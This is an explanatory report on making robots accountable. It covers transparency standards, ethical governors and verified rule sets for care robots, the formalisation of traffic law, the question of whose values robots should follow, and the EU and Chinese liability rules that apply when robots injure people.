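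Having a separate scale for each group reduces the conflict. A certifier can examine the source code without the company publishing it, and an investigator can read a log that the robot's users never see. A company can also be open about how it protects data without revealing the data. In one medical scenario from the draft, an assessor checks that the system encrypts patients' information and shares it only with a fixed list of providers.

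Even with separate scales, the cleaning robot has a conflict between privacy and transparency. nextVac promises that the robot's log won't contain personal data. But level 3 for investigators includes levels 1 and 2, so the robot must record its sensor inputs and be able to play back the situation around it. If it navigates by camera, it will record patients. nextVac could use laser sensors, blur faces before storing the images, or admit that it collects personal data and protect it. Each option has a drawback, and blurring could remove the detail that shows whether a patient had stepped in front of the robot. The specification should state which option the company has chosen.

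### Who uses the standard?

There is little public evidence up to December 2026 that manufacturers, regulators or courts use IEEE 7001. The best-documented assessments are still the invented ones in the 2021 paper. Of the 22 designers Schor and colleagues interviewed, 18 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, though the interviews took place before IEEE published 7001.

The OECD lists the standard in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes it among the technical standards to consider in *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, part of its guide to British AI policy. Researchers cite it too, including Yang and colleagues in their 2026 survey of trustworthy robots. None of this shows that anyone has tested a commercial robot against the standard's levels. IEEE's certification scheme for AI, CertifAIEd,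 also covers transparency, but IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the scheme as a complement to the standard, so a certificate wouldn't by itself show a robot's level for each group.

Other standards also address transparency. An ISO/IEC specification (2025) sets out what explanations should achieve for users, developers, auditors and regulators. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is a draft standard on record-keeping for AI systems under the EU's AI Act. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared the Act with six influential standards and guidelines, and found that their transparency requirements differed considerably and were often vague. The comparison did not include IEEE 7001. Its levels are more specific than many general calls for transparency, but a manufacturer that has to comply with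 European law will probably give priority to the standards written for that purpose.

Even if the law doesn't require it, a hospital could write the levels into its purchasing contract. If nextVac had to explain in that contract why its robot wouldn't log reasons, the hospital could challenge the decision before the robot reached a ward.

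## Can laws and human values be written into a robot's decisions?

IEEE 7001 covers what people can find out about a robot, not how it should behave, so a robot can reach a high level on every scale in the standard and still open the curtains on someone who is undressed. Some researchers therefore want robots to act on written norms. Engineers could check a robot's behavior against the norms before it is used, and after an accident the company could name the rule the robot followed. It would also be easier to hold someone accountable for a bad decision, since a person wrote or approved the rule.

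### Ethical governors

A common design leaves the robot's planner unchanged and adds a separate component, called an ethical governor, that checks each planned action before the motors carry it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the idea for armed robots. His governor blocked any attack that would break a constraint taken from the law of war.

A veto is not enough when every option is bad. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a governor that ranks the options. People first put abstract principles in a strict order, such as "do no harm" above "do not damage property". Other software labels each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the governor picks the least unethical action. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail on a slope, and it can steer into a pedestrian, a parked car or a flower bed it is supposed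 to keep off. The governor would choose the flower bed, or the car if there were no flower bed.

The labels depend on a prediction of what each action will do. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, use a "consequence engine" that estimates the likely outcome of every option before the governor chooses. Winfield and others had tried an early version in 2014, with small robots standing in for people who wander towards a hole. The rescuing robot reliably headed off one of them. When two were in danger, it sometimes went back and forth between them, because it kept recalculating the best option and had no rule for sticking to a choice. In 14 of 33 trials, both fell in.

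In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later designed a separate layer for a robot's ethical reasoning. The layer runs a belief-desire-intention program, so investigators can find the beliefs behind each choice in the program's trace.

### What verification can prove

Model checking, a method of formal verification that researchers also used for Care-O-bot, covers every combination of beliefs that a model of the governor allows, while tests cover only a sample of situations. If it finds no case in which the governor passes over a better option, engineers have proved that the governor, as modeled, never does so. Dennis and her colleagues did this for the consequence engine. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) lists other verified examples, including a smart home and an unmanned aircraft.

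The proof covers only the choices the governor makes from its beliefs. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the governor may steer the robot at her and the proof would still hold. Abstract terms such as "harm" are another problem because, as Charisi and colleagues point out, engineers can usually implement only one narrow reading of them. "Harm" might be defined as contact above a certain force, for example, which would leave out frightening or humiliating someone. Charisi and colleagues think explicit rules work best in limited settings where designers can predict the situations a robot will face.

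### SLEEC rules

A ranked list of principles is too coarse for a robot in a care home, where the right response to "open the curtains" depends on whether the person asking is dressed. Researchers at the University of York and their partners developed a more detailed format, called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain how to turn laws and human values into rules for a robot, using the example of one that helps people dress. They start with a principle such as autonomy and find something practical to stand for it, in this case following the user's instructions. They match this to something the robot can do and write a first rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. Then they look for problems, such as that opening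 the curtains could violate the user's privacy, and add an exception. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a further exception. If she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

Each rule therefore has the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies", often with a time limit. Exceptions are harder to program than they seem, and two groups interpret a chain of them differently. In the language used in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), the last exception that applies decides what the robot does. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a later exception counts only if all the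 earlier ones apply too.

The difference matters in one of their rules for a robot that coaches rehabilitation patients:

1. When the patient stops exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
2. Unless she did too few repetitions, in which case encourage her.
3. Unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her what she wants to do.
4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

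If a patient finishes all her repetitions but hurts her shoulder, the second line doesn't apply, so De Sanctis and colleagues' software ignores the fourth and shows her the next exercise. Under the York interpretation, the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and expect the robot's main program to deal with severe problems. But a nurse who approved the rule in plain English would probably expect the robot to call her.

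### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues work through the case of a user who falls at home. Their robot, ALMI, helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and it can call emergency support. The table shows each step in building the robot's rule for falls.

| When the user is on the floor | Problem |
|---|---|
| Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The robot calls even if she is unhurt and refuses help |
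| The same, unless she doesn't agree, in which case don't call for 4 minutes | An unconscious user can't agree, so the robot doesn't call |
| The same, unless she doesn't agree and is responsive, in which case don't call for 4 minutes | The rule can conflict with the one for smoke alarms |
| The same, unless she doesn't agree and is responsive, in which case don't call for 1 minute | The robot can now obey both rules, but may delay a fire call |

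The third version requires a new ability, because the robot has to find out whether she is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reply.

The smoke alarm rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of the alarm. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and immediately tells the robot not to call anyone. Under the third version, the robot may not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break one of the rules. If the alarm goes off at 12:03 instead, the deadline is 12:05, and the robot can obey both rules by waiting until the ban ends. The rules conflict only when the alarm goes off within about two minutes of the fall, which a reader could easily miss.

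Shortening the ban to one minute removes the contradiction, but it is a poor solution. The robot could delay a call about a fire because the user had refused help with a fall. Her refusal also counts for very little, since after a minute no rule forbids the call. It would be better to keep the longer ban and let a smoke alarm cancel it.

Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the rules would run on the robot, but they omit the condition that the user must be responsive. A robot programmed exactly as they describe would never call for help for an unconscious user unless there was also a fire.

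Engineers therefore have to check both the rules themselves and whether the robot's design follows them. In one candidate design, ALMI gave priority to finishing its current task. Verification software found a sequence of events in which the robot kept fetching ingredients after the fall and called for help five minutes later, a minute too late.

### Finding faults in a set of rules

The York researchers and their partners use two kinds of software to find such faults. One compares rules in pairs and keeps track of time. The other, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes, translates all the rules into logic and checks which sequences of events they allow.

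The second tool checks whether a rule is redundant by looking for a sequence of events that breaks it but obeys all the other rules. If there is none, the rule is redundant. For example, a robot might have to signal as soon as the user asks it to open the curtains, and then open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request would be redundant. The tool also finds rules so strict that they stop the robot doing its job, and gaps in the rules that let the robot do something its designers have listed as a concern.

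Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, used software to check 233 rules written for nine systems, including care robots, a forest drone and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. The rule writers, who included a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and engineers, had already reviewed the rules by hand. The software still found 20 conflicts, eight redundant rules, two cases of excessive strictness and 38 gaps. Every system had at least one gap, and the car had nine.

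This is good evidence that careful people overlook faults in their own rules. But the rule writers also co-wrote the paper, and the tool can find a gap only if somebody has listed the concern. If nobody had thought of an unconscious user, the tool would not have reported a problem with ALMI's rule.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested whether a robot could apply SLEEC rules while it was working. Their enforcement layer produced the correct response in all 750 tests, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most care tasks. The team supplied the test conditions directly instead of using the robot's sensors. One of the nine rules forbids waking a patient during REM sleep, for example, but the tests don't show whether the robot could recognise REM sleep. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but the prototype couldn't yet enforce time limits.

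### Translating traffic law

Traffic laws can be hard to program even though they are already written down, because they were written for human drivers, who can usually work out what "a safe distance" means. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff proposed translating such rules into precise logic, so that people could check whether a car had obeyed them before a collision.

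German law generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A simple mathematical version is:

gap > vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b how hard it can brake, while u and c are the speed and braking of the vehicle in front. If both travel at 20 metres a second and brake equally hard, a car that reacts in half a second needs a gap of more than 10 metres. If the vehicle in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car behind only at 6, the required gap rises to about 18 metres. The law doesn't give these braking figures, so an engineer or a regulator has to choose them, and the choice determines how much risk other people face.

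Even this rule needs an exception, because another driver can cut in and suddenly make the gap too short. When Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in 2020, they therefore gave the car a short time to restore the gap.

A ban on crossing a solid line needs several exceptions. Burton and colleagues noted that a car that never crosses one may stop abruptly behind an obstacle and cause a crash. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if necessary and the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. The regulations behind the Code also exempt circumstances outside the driver's control. A program can check a cyclist's speed fairly easily, but somebody has to decide which circumstances count as outside a car's control.

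Another approach is to rank the rules, as Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 with "rulebooks". Each rule measures how seriously a planned path would violate it. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Designers can leave some rules unranked against each other.

Suppose a car has three rules: don't hit anyone, don't cross a solid line, and keep moving. If the line rule ranks above the rule to keep moving, the car will wait behind a fallen tree until somebody removes it. If the ranking is reversed, the car will cross the line whenever that saves a few seconds and nobody is in the way. A sensible driver wouldn't do either. The designers could specify that waiting violates the rule to keep moving only after a minute or when the lane is completely blocked, but then they are writing exceptions again. Ranking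 works best for settling the conflicts that remain after the exceptions are written.

### Whose values?

Somebody has to choose the exceptions and the order. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) argues that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles, and that such a consensus is likely in many areas where people will use robots. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* replies that neither philosophers nor the public agree on moral principles. Both can be right, because people who disagree about moral theory may still agree that a robot shouldn't open the curtains on someone who is undressed. Agreeing on what the robot should do after a fall is harder, because a family might want it to call an ambulance regardless of the user's wishes, while the user might prefer to risk lying on the floor.

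#### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport ministry asked a commission of experts, chaired by a former constitutional judge, to consider these questions for automated driving. The commission published 20 rules in 2017. It held that automated cars are justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human drivers. In an unavoidable accident, protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. The car may not choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be acceptable, but a car may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

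The commission also concluded that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. It therefore ruled out some answers but did not claim to have a complete one. Germany adopted part of the commission's position in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

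#### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues used a website, the Moral Machine, to ask the public whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

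Programming cars to follow the survey's preference for sparing the young would go against the German commission's rule against discriminating by age.

The survey is also weaker evidence of public values than its size suggests. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young, male and university-educated. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed that the format also affected the answers. When they gave people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it for characteristics such as age and sex. Other critics object that the scenarios specify exactly who will die, while a real car's estimates are uncertain and it can usually just brake. A majority can also be wrong about how to treat a minority. The survey is useful for showing where people disagree, but it is a poor basis for a car's rules.

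#### Involving the people affected

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues recommend bringing together users, carers, advocacy groups, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public to write the rules. When they can't agree, the team should identify the disagreement and decide how to proceed despite it. Calinescu and colleagues add that cancelling the robot can be the right decision.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, suggest that participants use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing rules as if they didn't know their own place in society. In experiments the paper cites, people who did this tended to favour the worst off. The paper's example is a care robot whose user doesn't want her medication. The rule can depend on how urgent the medicine is, but people choose the rule in advance and the robot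 only carries it out.

Studies often fall short of these recommendations. De Sanctis and colleagues had four academics review the rehabilitation rules, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, but didn't have any patients review them. A patient might have pointed out that people in pain don't always want encouragement. ALMI's designers, by contrast, chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

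A robot could also follow its user's values. *Machine ethics in care* discusses care robots as "moral avatars" that act on their users' behalf to increase their autonomy. This would suit the fall case, since a user could decide beforehand when the robot may ignore her refusal. It is less suitable when the robot's decisions affect other people. Her neighbours need someone to report a fire even if she wouldn't, and pedestrians have no say in the settings of a passing car.

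### Explicit rules or learned behaviour?

The best argument for letting robots learn is that nobody can write enough rules. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* argues that human behaviour is too complex and variable to program entirely in advance. A robot trained on many examples might respond sensibly to a situation its designers never imagined, and could pick up customs that people follow but can't explain.

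A car that learns from human drivers may also learn to break the speed limit. A regulator can't find the part of a neural network that permits speeding, and retraining the network might change other behavior too. The regulator can read an explicit rule, object to it and have the manufacturer change it in every car.

Machine learning can sometimes produce explicit rules. Charisi and colleagues describe a program trained on pairs of actions, with the more ethical action in each pair labelled. Each action has scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and the program searches for a principle that fits the examples. People can inspect the principle before a robot uses it, but they still have to choose the examples and scores.

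Recent work combines the two approaches in other ways. De Sanctis and colleagues' layer can sit on top of a learned controller and override its plans. Calinescu and colleagues propose using the rules first to label training examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and then to limit the robot's actions while it operates. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control in Autonomous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats ethical considerations as a risk that varies across the robot's possible movements, but keeps some safety constraints fixed.

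Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave language models rules in ordinary English, which they called "robot constitutions" (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They used a model to generate rules from images and hospital injury reports, then tested whether models judged proposed robot behaviour as people did. With the best constitution, models agreed with people in 84.3% of cases, more than with human-written rules or none. Such a constitution is useful for catching hazards nobody listed, but the error rate is far too high for it to be a robot's only safeguard.

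These combinations still depend on learned perception. A rule about an undressed user works only if a neural network recognises that she is undressed, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that combining learning with rules leaves reliability problems unsolved. A governor can easily veto a plan labelled "open the curtains", but a vision-language-action model may produce only a series of arm movements. The governor would then have to predict that the movements will open the curtains before it could apply the rule.

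For now, explicit rules are most convincing for a few serious matters that a robot can detect reliably, such as a smoke alarm or a speed limit. Learned behaviour is better suited to less serious choices, such as how close to stand or when to offer encouragement, where mistakes are easier to correct.

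## What does the law require of those who make and use robots?

A manufacturer can leave out a data recorder, a "why" button or an ethical governor unless a law or a customer requires one. The European Union has the most extensive legal requirements of this kind. Its laws give rights to people affected by automated decisions, set safety requirements for machines, and make manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. China and the United States rely more on lawsuits after someone is hurt.

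### The right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, for example with a person's explicit consent. That person can then contest the decision, ask for a human to intervene, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

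Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase covers the reasons for a particular decision. Wachter and her colleagues thought in 2017 that it didn't, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the argument with its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

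The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from her data to the result. The explanation had to be one she could understand, so a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. The agency couldn't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It would have to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

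The court suggested a counterfactual explanation about the customer's personal data, but the sunlight that stopped the hospital robot isn't anyone's personal data.

The GDPR fits a refused loan better than a collision. If a delivery robot broke a pedestrian's wrist, she would have to argue that its movement was a decision about her, which is difficult if the robot never detected her. She would also have to show that the decision used her personal data. A camera image in which she is recognisable would count, but a laser scan that shows her as a cluster of dots probably wouldn't. And if the cause was a worn brake, even a perfect account of how the robot used her data would not reveal it.

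She may get more help from an older, simpler right, which lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That could include the robot's video of the accident, though the company may have to hide other people's faces and can't provide the recording if the robot has overwritten it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users of connected products, including robot owners, access to the data those products generate. The Act covers readily available data such as sensor readings, but generally not the conclusions the company's software draws from them, and it gives bystanders no right to the data.

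The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation, but it doesn't normally cover robots. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She must think the effect harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and a broken wrist would seem to meet that condition. However, the right covers only systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Robots normally count as high-risk under a separate category, because AI controls their safety.

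Both rights could apply to a security robot that used face recognition to refuse someone entry to a building, but they would be of little use to someone the robot had run over.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct duties

The AI Act's strictest requirements are for makers of high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. The Act's main duties apply directly only to products in Section A, so they no longer apply directly to machinery.

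The only parts of the Act that now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are the rule that classifies it as high-risk, an article that lets member states permit real-world tests, and a group of closing provisions that mostly amend other laws. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, will apply only once machinery law contains its own AI requirements.

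The European Commission has to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. It must do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- logging, information for users and human oversight
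- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management and keeping the logs
- monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, a year later than the AI Act would originally have covered machinery. The duty to report serious incidents could greatly improve accountability. Under the AI Act, a maker normally has to report within 15 days, and similar reports from robot makers would start to supply the missing accident figures for homes and streets.

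#### What industry and the unions wanted

Engineering companies had campaigned for the move. The German machinery association VDMA and the European industry federation Orgalim objected to making one machine satisfy two overlapping laws. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the wider package as deregulation at workers' expense. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

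The industry has a good argument against duplication. Assessing a camera that stops a robot arm when a person comes near once under each law would add cost without necessarily making anyone safer. But the duties that the Commission must carry over are those of the makers of machines. The AI Act also has duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning oversight to competent people, keeping logs for at least six months, and telling workers before introducing such a system at their workplace. The European Union regulation doesn't require the Commission to carry these over. National employment law may fill some of the gap, but the unions still have reason to worry.

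#### Medical robots and toys

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk AI in a surgical robot from 2 August 2028. But by August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before the 2028 deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

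Toys also stay in Section A. A robot that helps patients stand up could be a medical device or a machine, depending largely on the purpose its manufacturer declares, so two similar robots on the same ward could follow different regulatory routes.

A manufacturer might also try to avoid the high-risk category by describing its AI as a convenience. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new official wording, under which AI used only for things like convenience or performance doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people does. Software that a home robot uses to recognise people would therefore count, even if the manufacturer called it a convenience.

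### What the Machinery Regulation requires by itself

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for about a year and a half its own rules will be the main safety requirements for AI in new machines. Several of these rules specifically address machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy.

A machine of this kind must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards the maker can foresee from how the machine will change. For machines in general, a log of each safety software version uploaded after sale must also be kept for five years after the upload.

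This is the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory ethical black box for robots. A year is also far longer than the 24 hours of data held by the recorder in Rose's care robot. But under the regulation, the records are meant "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority asks, and an injured person gets no right of access to them. A manufacturer could argue that "exclusively" keeps the records out of a lawsuit, although a court that can order disclosure of relevant evidence would have good reason to reject that argument.

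A section on ergonomics also imposes a duty to explain. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine has to communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", to its operators in a way they can understand. Because the duty concerns planned actions, it resembles the IEEE standard's "what if" function more than an explanation after an accident. It covers only operators, who include people who use, clean or repair the machine but not passers-by. Unlike the IEEE definition of transparency, the provision doesn't mention honesty, so a merely plausible reason could satisfy it.

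"Self-evolving" most naturally describes a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. If that reading is right, a robot whose neural network stopped learning before sale would be exempt from the recording and explanation duties, although its decisions may be just as hard to understand. It might also be exempt from the coming AI requirements, which apply to high-risk systems, because self-evolving safety software is what makes an outside assessment compulsory for most robots. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by stating that the term also covers networks that stop learning before sale.

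Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly clearly a household appliance, but a humanoid that does the laundry and helps its owner out of a chair is much harder to classify.

### Strict liability for defective robots

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, sets out who pays when safety rules fail to prevent an injury. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985. National parliaments have to write it into their own law, so some details will vary between countries.

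Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. To decide this, a court considers the robot's ability to keep learning, the effect of other products connected to it, and the needs of the people it is for. A robot for frail people may therefore have to meet a higher standard than one for warehouse staff.

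The directive treats software as a product. The maker of a robot's vision software can be liable alongside the maker of the robot, unless the software is open-source and its developers supplied it outside any commercial activity. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control.

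This deals with much of the problem Matthias raised about machines that learn. The preamble to the directive states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

The manufacturer still has some defences. It isn't liable if the defect results from obeying a legal requirement, or if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The second, called the development risks defence, depends on what was known generally, even if the company had never seen its neural network fail in that way. Engineers have known for years that image recognition fails unpredictably in unfamiliar scenes, so a company that had not tested on shiny floors should find the defence hard to use.

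### A home robot breaks its owner's wrist

An invented case shows how these rules apply together. A Chinese company makes a wheeled home robot with an arm and sells it in the EU as machinery. A Dutch importer supplies one to a shop in February 2027, and a retired teacher called Ana buys it. In September the maker installs an update over the internet. In October the robot is carrying her laundry when it turns sharply in the hallway, knocks her over and breaks her wrist.

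The new directive applies because the importer first supplied this particular robot after 9 December 2026. If the robot had been in the shop's stockroom in November 2026, the 1985 rules would probably apply, even though the accident happened in 2027.

**Who can she sue?** Ana can claim against the manufacturer and the importer. Suing the importer means she doesn't have to enforce a judgment in China. If she couldn't identify either, she could ask the shop to name a responsible company, and the shop would itself become liable if it didn't do so within a month.

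**How does Ana get the evidence?** She can start by requesting the robot's sensor data under the Data Act. If she sues, she first has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records, photographs of the hallway and the date of the update. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate, and this power could matter more to Ana than any right to an explanation.

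**How does she prove a defect?** She may not have to prove one fully. A presumption of defect is a rule under which a court treats a product as defective unless its maker proves otherwise, and there are four ways to get one:

| Ground for the presumption | How it could help Ana | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | The company ignores an order to produce the log | The company may have recorded nothing to disclose |
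| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot moved outside its permitted space | She may need a regulator or an expert to discover the breach |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | It hit her while she was standing still | The company may reply that she stepped into its path |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect is likely | A neural network chose the turn, and nobody can explain it | She still has to show that a defect is likely |

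The weakness in the first row is that a company can disclose only the evidence it has, so a robot with a poor recorder might leave Ana worse off than one with a good recorder. She could argue that the Machinery Regulation required a record, but that duty exists to show conformity, and it isn't obvious that a court would see it as meant to prevent injuries like hers. A rule that presumed a defect whenever a required record was missing would remove the incentive to record too little.

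The last row matters most for learned behaviour, since without it a claim could fail simply because the neural network is opaque. If the court finds a defect, it can also presume that the defect caused the fall, because a broken wrist is a typical injury when a robot hits someone while turning.

The company can try to rebut each presumption, for instance with a log showing that Ana grabbed the arm. It can't escape liability by pointing out that the fault arrived with the September update, because it controlled the update. If Ana had ignored a clear warning to keep the hallway free of rugs, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

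Under the directive, she can claim compensation for her injury, any medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property such as the phone in her pocket. The directive doesn't cover the robot itself, so she would have to claim for that under the contract of sale. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

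Ana may still never find out why the robot turned, because legal presumptions let a court award compensation without anyone establishing the cause. Only a regulator that receives accident reports and has the power to demand the records could find out whether the same update is endangering other owners.

#### When a care home owns the robot

If a care home had owned the robot, Ana could still claim against the manufacturer, because the directive protects anyone injured, not just buyers. But a claim against the care home for training its staff badly or ignoring a warning light would depend on national law and usually require proof of fault.

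The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and presume that a breach of duty led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Part of the liability gap that Burton and colleagues describe therefore remains open. If a hospital badly supervises a well-made robot and a patient is hurt, the new directive makes it easier for the patient to claim against the manufacturer, which may have done nothing wrong, but not against the hospital.

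### China's debate about robot injuries

China has had a series of robot injuries in public places, many involving children. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* ("A child running in a restaurant is knocked down by a food delivery robot: who is responsible?"), a *People's Daily* article by Zhao and Wang (2026), describes one case that reached court. In March 2024, a restaurant robot in Chaozhou knocked over a three-year-old and cut the child's brow. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child.

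The court ordered the restaurant to pay half of the loss. It found that the restaurant hadn't proved it took proper care to keep customers safe, and that the parent was also at fault for poor supervision. This was a sensible use of ordinary law and required no new legal theory for robots. But the article mentions no claim against the manufacturer and no examination of the robot's data, so the judgment as reported doesn't explain why a robot built to work among diners didn't stop.

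Other cases never reach court. In March 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts in a shopping centre in Linyi hit a boy who had climbed over the safety line. Zhao and Pan (2026), in the *Legal Daily* report *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* ("Robot rental disputes are frequent: how to determine responsibility"), quote a rental worker who said the robot couldn't promptly stop a routine once it had received the command. The company paid all the boy's medical costs. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth. According to 胡, the settlement took more than nine months.

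#### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

China has no general AI law, so its courts apply the Civil Code and other existing statutes. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinion on hearing AI disputes according to law") to guide lower courts. Under its third point, someone who causes harm with AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. In judging fault, a court should consider how autonomous the system was, how transparent the technology and information were, what the developer did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it.

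Transparency therefore has a legal effect in China even without a right to an explanation. If a company tells its customers how a robot can fail, a court has some reason to think the company took care.

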